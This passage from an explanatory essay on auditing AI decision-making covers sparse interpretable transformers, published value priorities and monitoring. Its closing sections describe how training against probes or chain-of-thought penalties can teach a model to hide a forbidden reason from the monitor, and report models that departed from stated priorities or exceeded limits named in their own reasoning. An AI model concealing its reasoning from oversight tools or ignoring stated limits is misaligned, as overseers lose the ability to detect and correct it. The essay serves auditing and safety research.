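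The case for tolerating leakage is that the list of concepts may be incomplete. If tenants care about a view and no concept covers it, a model confined to the listed concepts will choose worse flats, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* notes that this restriction can substantially reduce accuracy. A developer could add the missing concept, or round every score to yes or no and accept the lower accuracy. The developer could also put the unnamed information in a separate, labelled channel. The auditor still couldn't read it, but could switch it off and count how many decisions change.

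### Language models with few connections

A language model would need far more concepts than anyone could list in advance. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for concepts in a model after training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI instead changed the training to make the model easier to read. They set all but the largest weights in each part of the network to zero after every training step. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained, so each unit had only a few connections.

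The researchers trained the models on Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do the task while the rest of the network stayed frozen at its average activations. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

The circuit for closing a quotation has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first unit to find the mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the text, where the model writes the matching mark. Removing a task's circuit and leaving everything else in place sharply reduced performance.

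The researchers used another circuit to predict a failure. The model decides whether a list is inside another list by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole text. They reasoned that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The model made this error, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. An auditor who sampled only short lists would have missed the problem.

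Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and use as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues could not scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping them interpretable, whereas the larger DeepSeek model uses 49 billion parameters for each token. The researchers think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. People also had to work out what the circuits did, which took about a day for each of the three they studied closely.

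To get around the cost, the researchers trained sparse models alongside existing ordinary ones, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. When they changed a sparse model's unit for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, that model became much more likely to write the other type. They suggest building sparse counterparts for narrow but important behaviour, such as deception, though these first results concern only punctuation in code.

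A later paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), makes a stronger claim in its title but cites a post with a title suggesting that such circuits may be "interpretable yet unfaithful". Gao and colleagues also say that freezing units at their averages is an imperfect test of faithfulness. Each of their tasks had one right answer, so the circuits show how a model keeps track of information but not how it would weigh light against rent.

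### Writing the priorities down

Developers who can't make a model's weighing readable can still publish how they want the model to weigh considerations. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec both state what should come first in a conflict. The constitution generally puts safety ahead of helpfulness. The Model Spec ranks instructions by their source: OpenAI first, then the business that uses the model, then the user.

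A ranking gives less information than a set of weights. If a document for the flat system ranked quiet above light, a system that followed it strictly would choose a flat that was one mark quieter even if it had no windows. Hardly anyone would want that, so the developer must expect the system to make exceptions, but the document doesn't specify at what rate. Training determines the rate, and an auditor has to measure it from the system's choices.

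Under a proposal called value-based transparency, developers would list the values they considered, explain how they understood each one, make it measurable, report the results, and say how they resolved conflicts between values. For a system that detects benefit fraud, fairness might mean that innocent people in every group face the same risk of a false accusation, and the developer would publish that risk for each group. Readers may learn little from a disclosure without results. In April 2024, for example, Amsterdam's public algorithm register explained how the developers of a system that flags illegal holiday rentals had tried to avoid overfitting, but it gave no accuracy figure for the system.

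*Governance by Glass-Box* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to check such commitments without access to the model. First, people translate each value into rules about inputs and outputs. For a bank's mortgage system, respecting privacy might mean using only personal information that the tax agency already has, and fairness might mean, at a minimum, approving every request below a certain share of the applicant's means. Then a monitor checks whether the system follows the rules.

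People can read and debate the translation, and the same check works for a neural network or a hand-written program. But the check establishes only that decisions stay within bounds. A system could obey every rule and still favour one letting agency whenever the rules allow either flat. Aler Tubella and colleagues also warn that overly rough rules may forbid behaviour that respects the value, and that overly specific ones may prevent the system from adapting.

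### Do models follow stated priorities?

An auditor can test whether a system follows a published priority between two principles. The auditor writes requests where the system can't satisfy both, varies how much is at stake for each, and records which one the response favours.

Stating a priority doesn't ensure that a model follows it. In Che and Wu's experiments, models sometimes departed from the order of values stated in the prompt. Khan and colleagues' instruction not to favour any news outlet sometimes increased the bias. GPT-6 Astra often exceeded limits mentioned in its own reasoning.

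The experiments put all of these priorities in the prompt. A developer can also train a model on its constitution or specification over a long period, which may work better, so the experiments don't measure how often the published documents fail. They do show why an auditor should keep separate records of the weighing the developer intended and the weighing found in the system's choices. Where the two differ, the document still helps, because the auditor can use it to tell that the behaviour is a fault and not a policy.

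### Training through the display

If auditors can see part of a model's weighing, developers might use that information to correct it. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, one writer's interpretation of the views of Olah, then an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, describes this hope. People usually judge a model by its answers, but with a good enough interface they could also judge how it reached them, much as a teacher asks students to show their work, and train it to decide "for the right reasons".

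The post also quotes a warning from Olah and his co-authors that developers would then be training the model to look right in the interface, and might be fooled. Suppose a probe detects when the flat system represents the letting agency, and training penalises the system whenever the probe responds. The system can lower the penalty by ignoring the agency or by representing it in a way the probe doesn't detect. Penalising a chain of thought for mentioning a forbidden reason creates the same problem.

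Developers train concept bottleneck models to produce scores that look right to people. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* found that, in the models that use a list of numbers for each concept, leakage between concepts increased as training put more emphasis on getting the concepts right.

The danger depends on how much of the decision the display leaves out. In an additive model, if a developer flattens the agency's curve and removes its heatmaps, the agency can affect the decision only through other inputs correlated with it. A probe covers only one of many directions in a network's activations, so the others may still carry the same information.

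*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* gives more weight to a safer use, in which the developer inspects the finished model and starts again if something is wrong. The post notes that this works only if the model isn't trying to deceive the tools. Even without deception, repeated attempts can select for problems that the tools miss. Suppose 90 of 100 training runs produce a visible preference for the agency, 5 produce one that the tool can't detect, and 5 produce none. A developer who retrains until a model passes has a 50% chance of ending up with a hidden preference, although only 5% of runs produce one. An auditor should therefore ask how many models failed before this one passed, and test it with at least one tool that the developer didn't use to train or select it.
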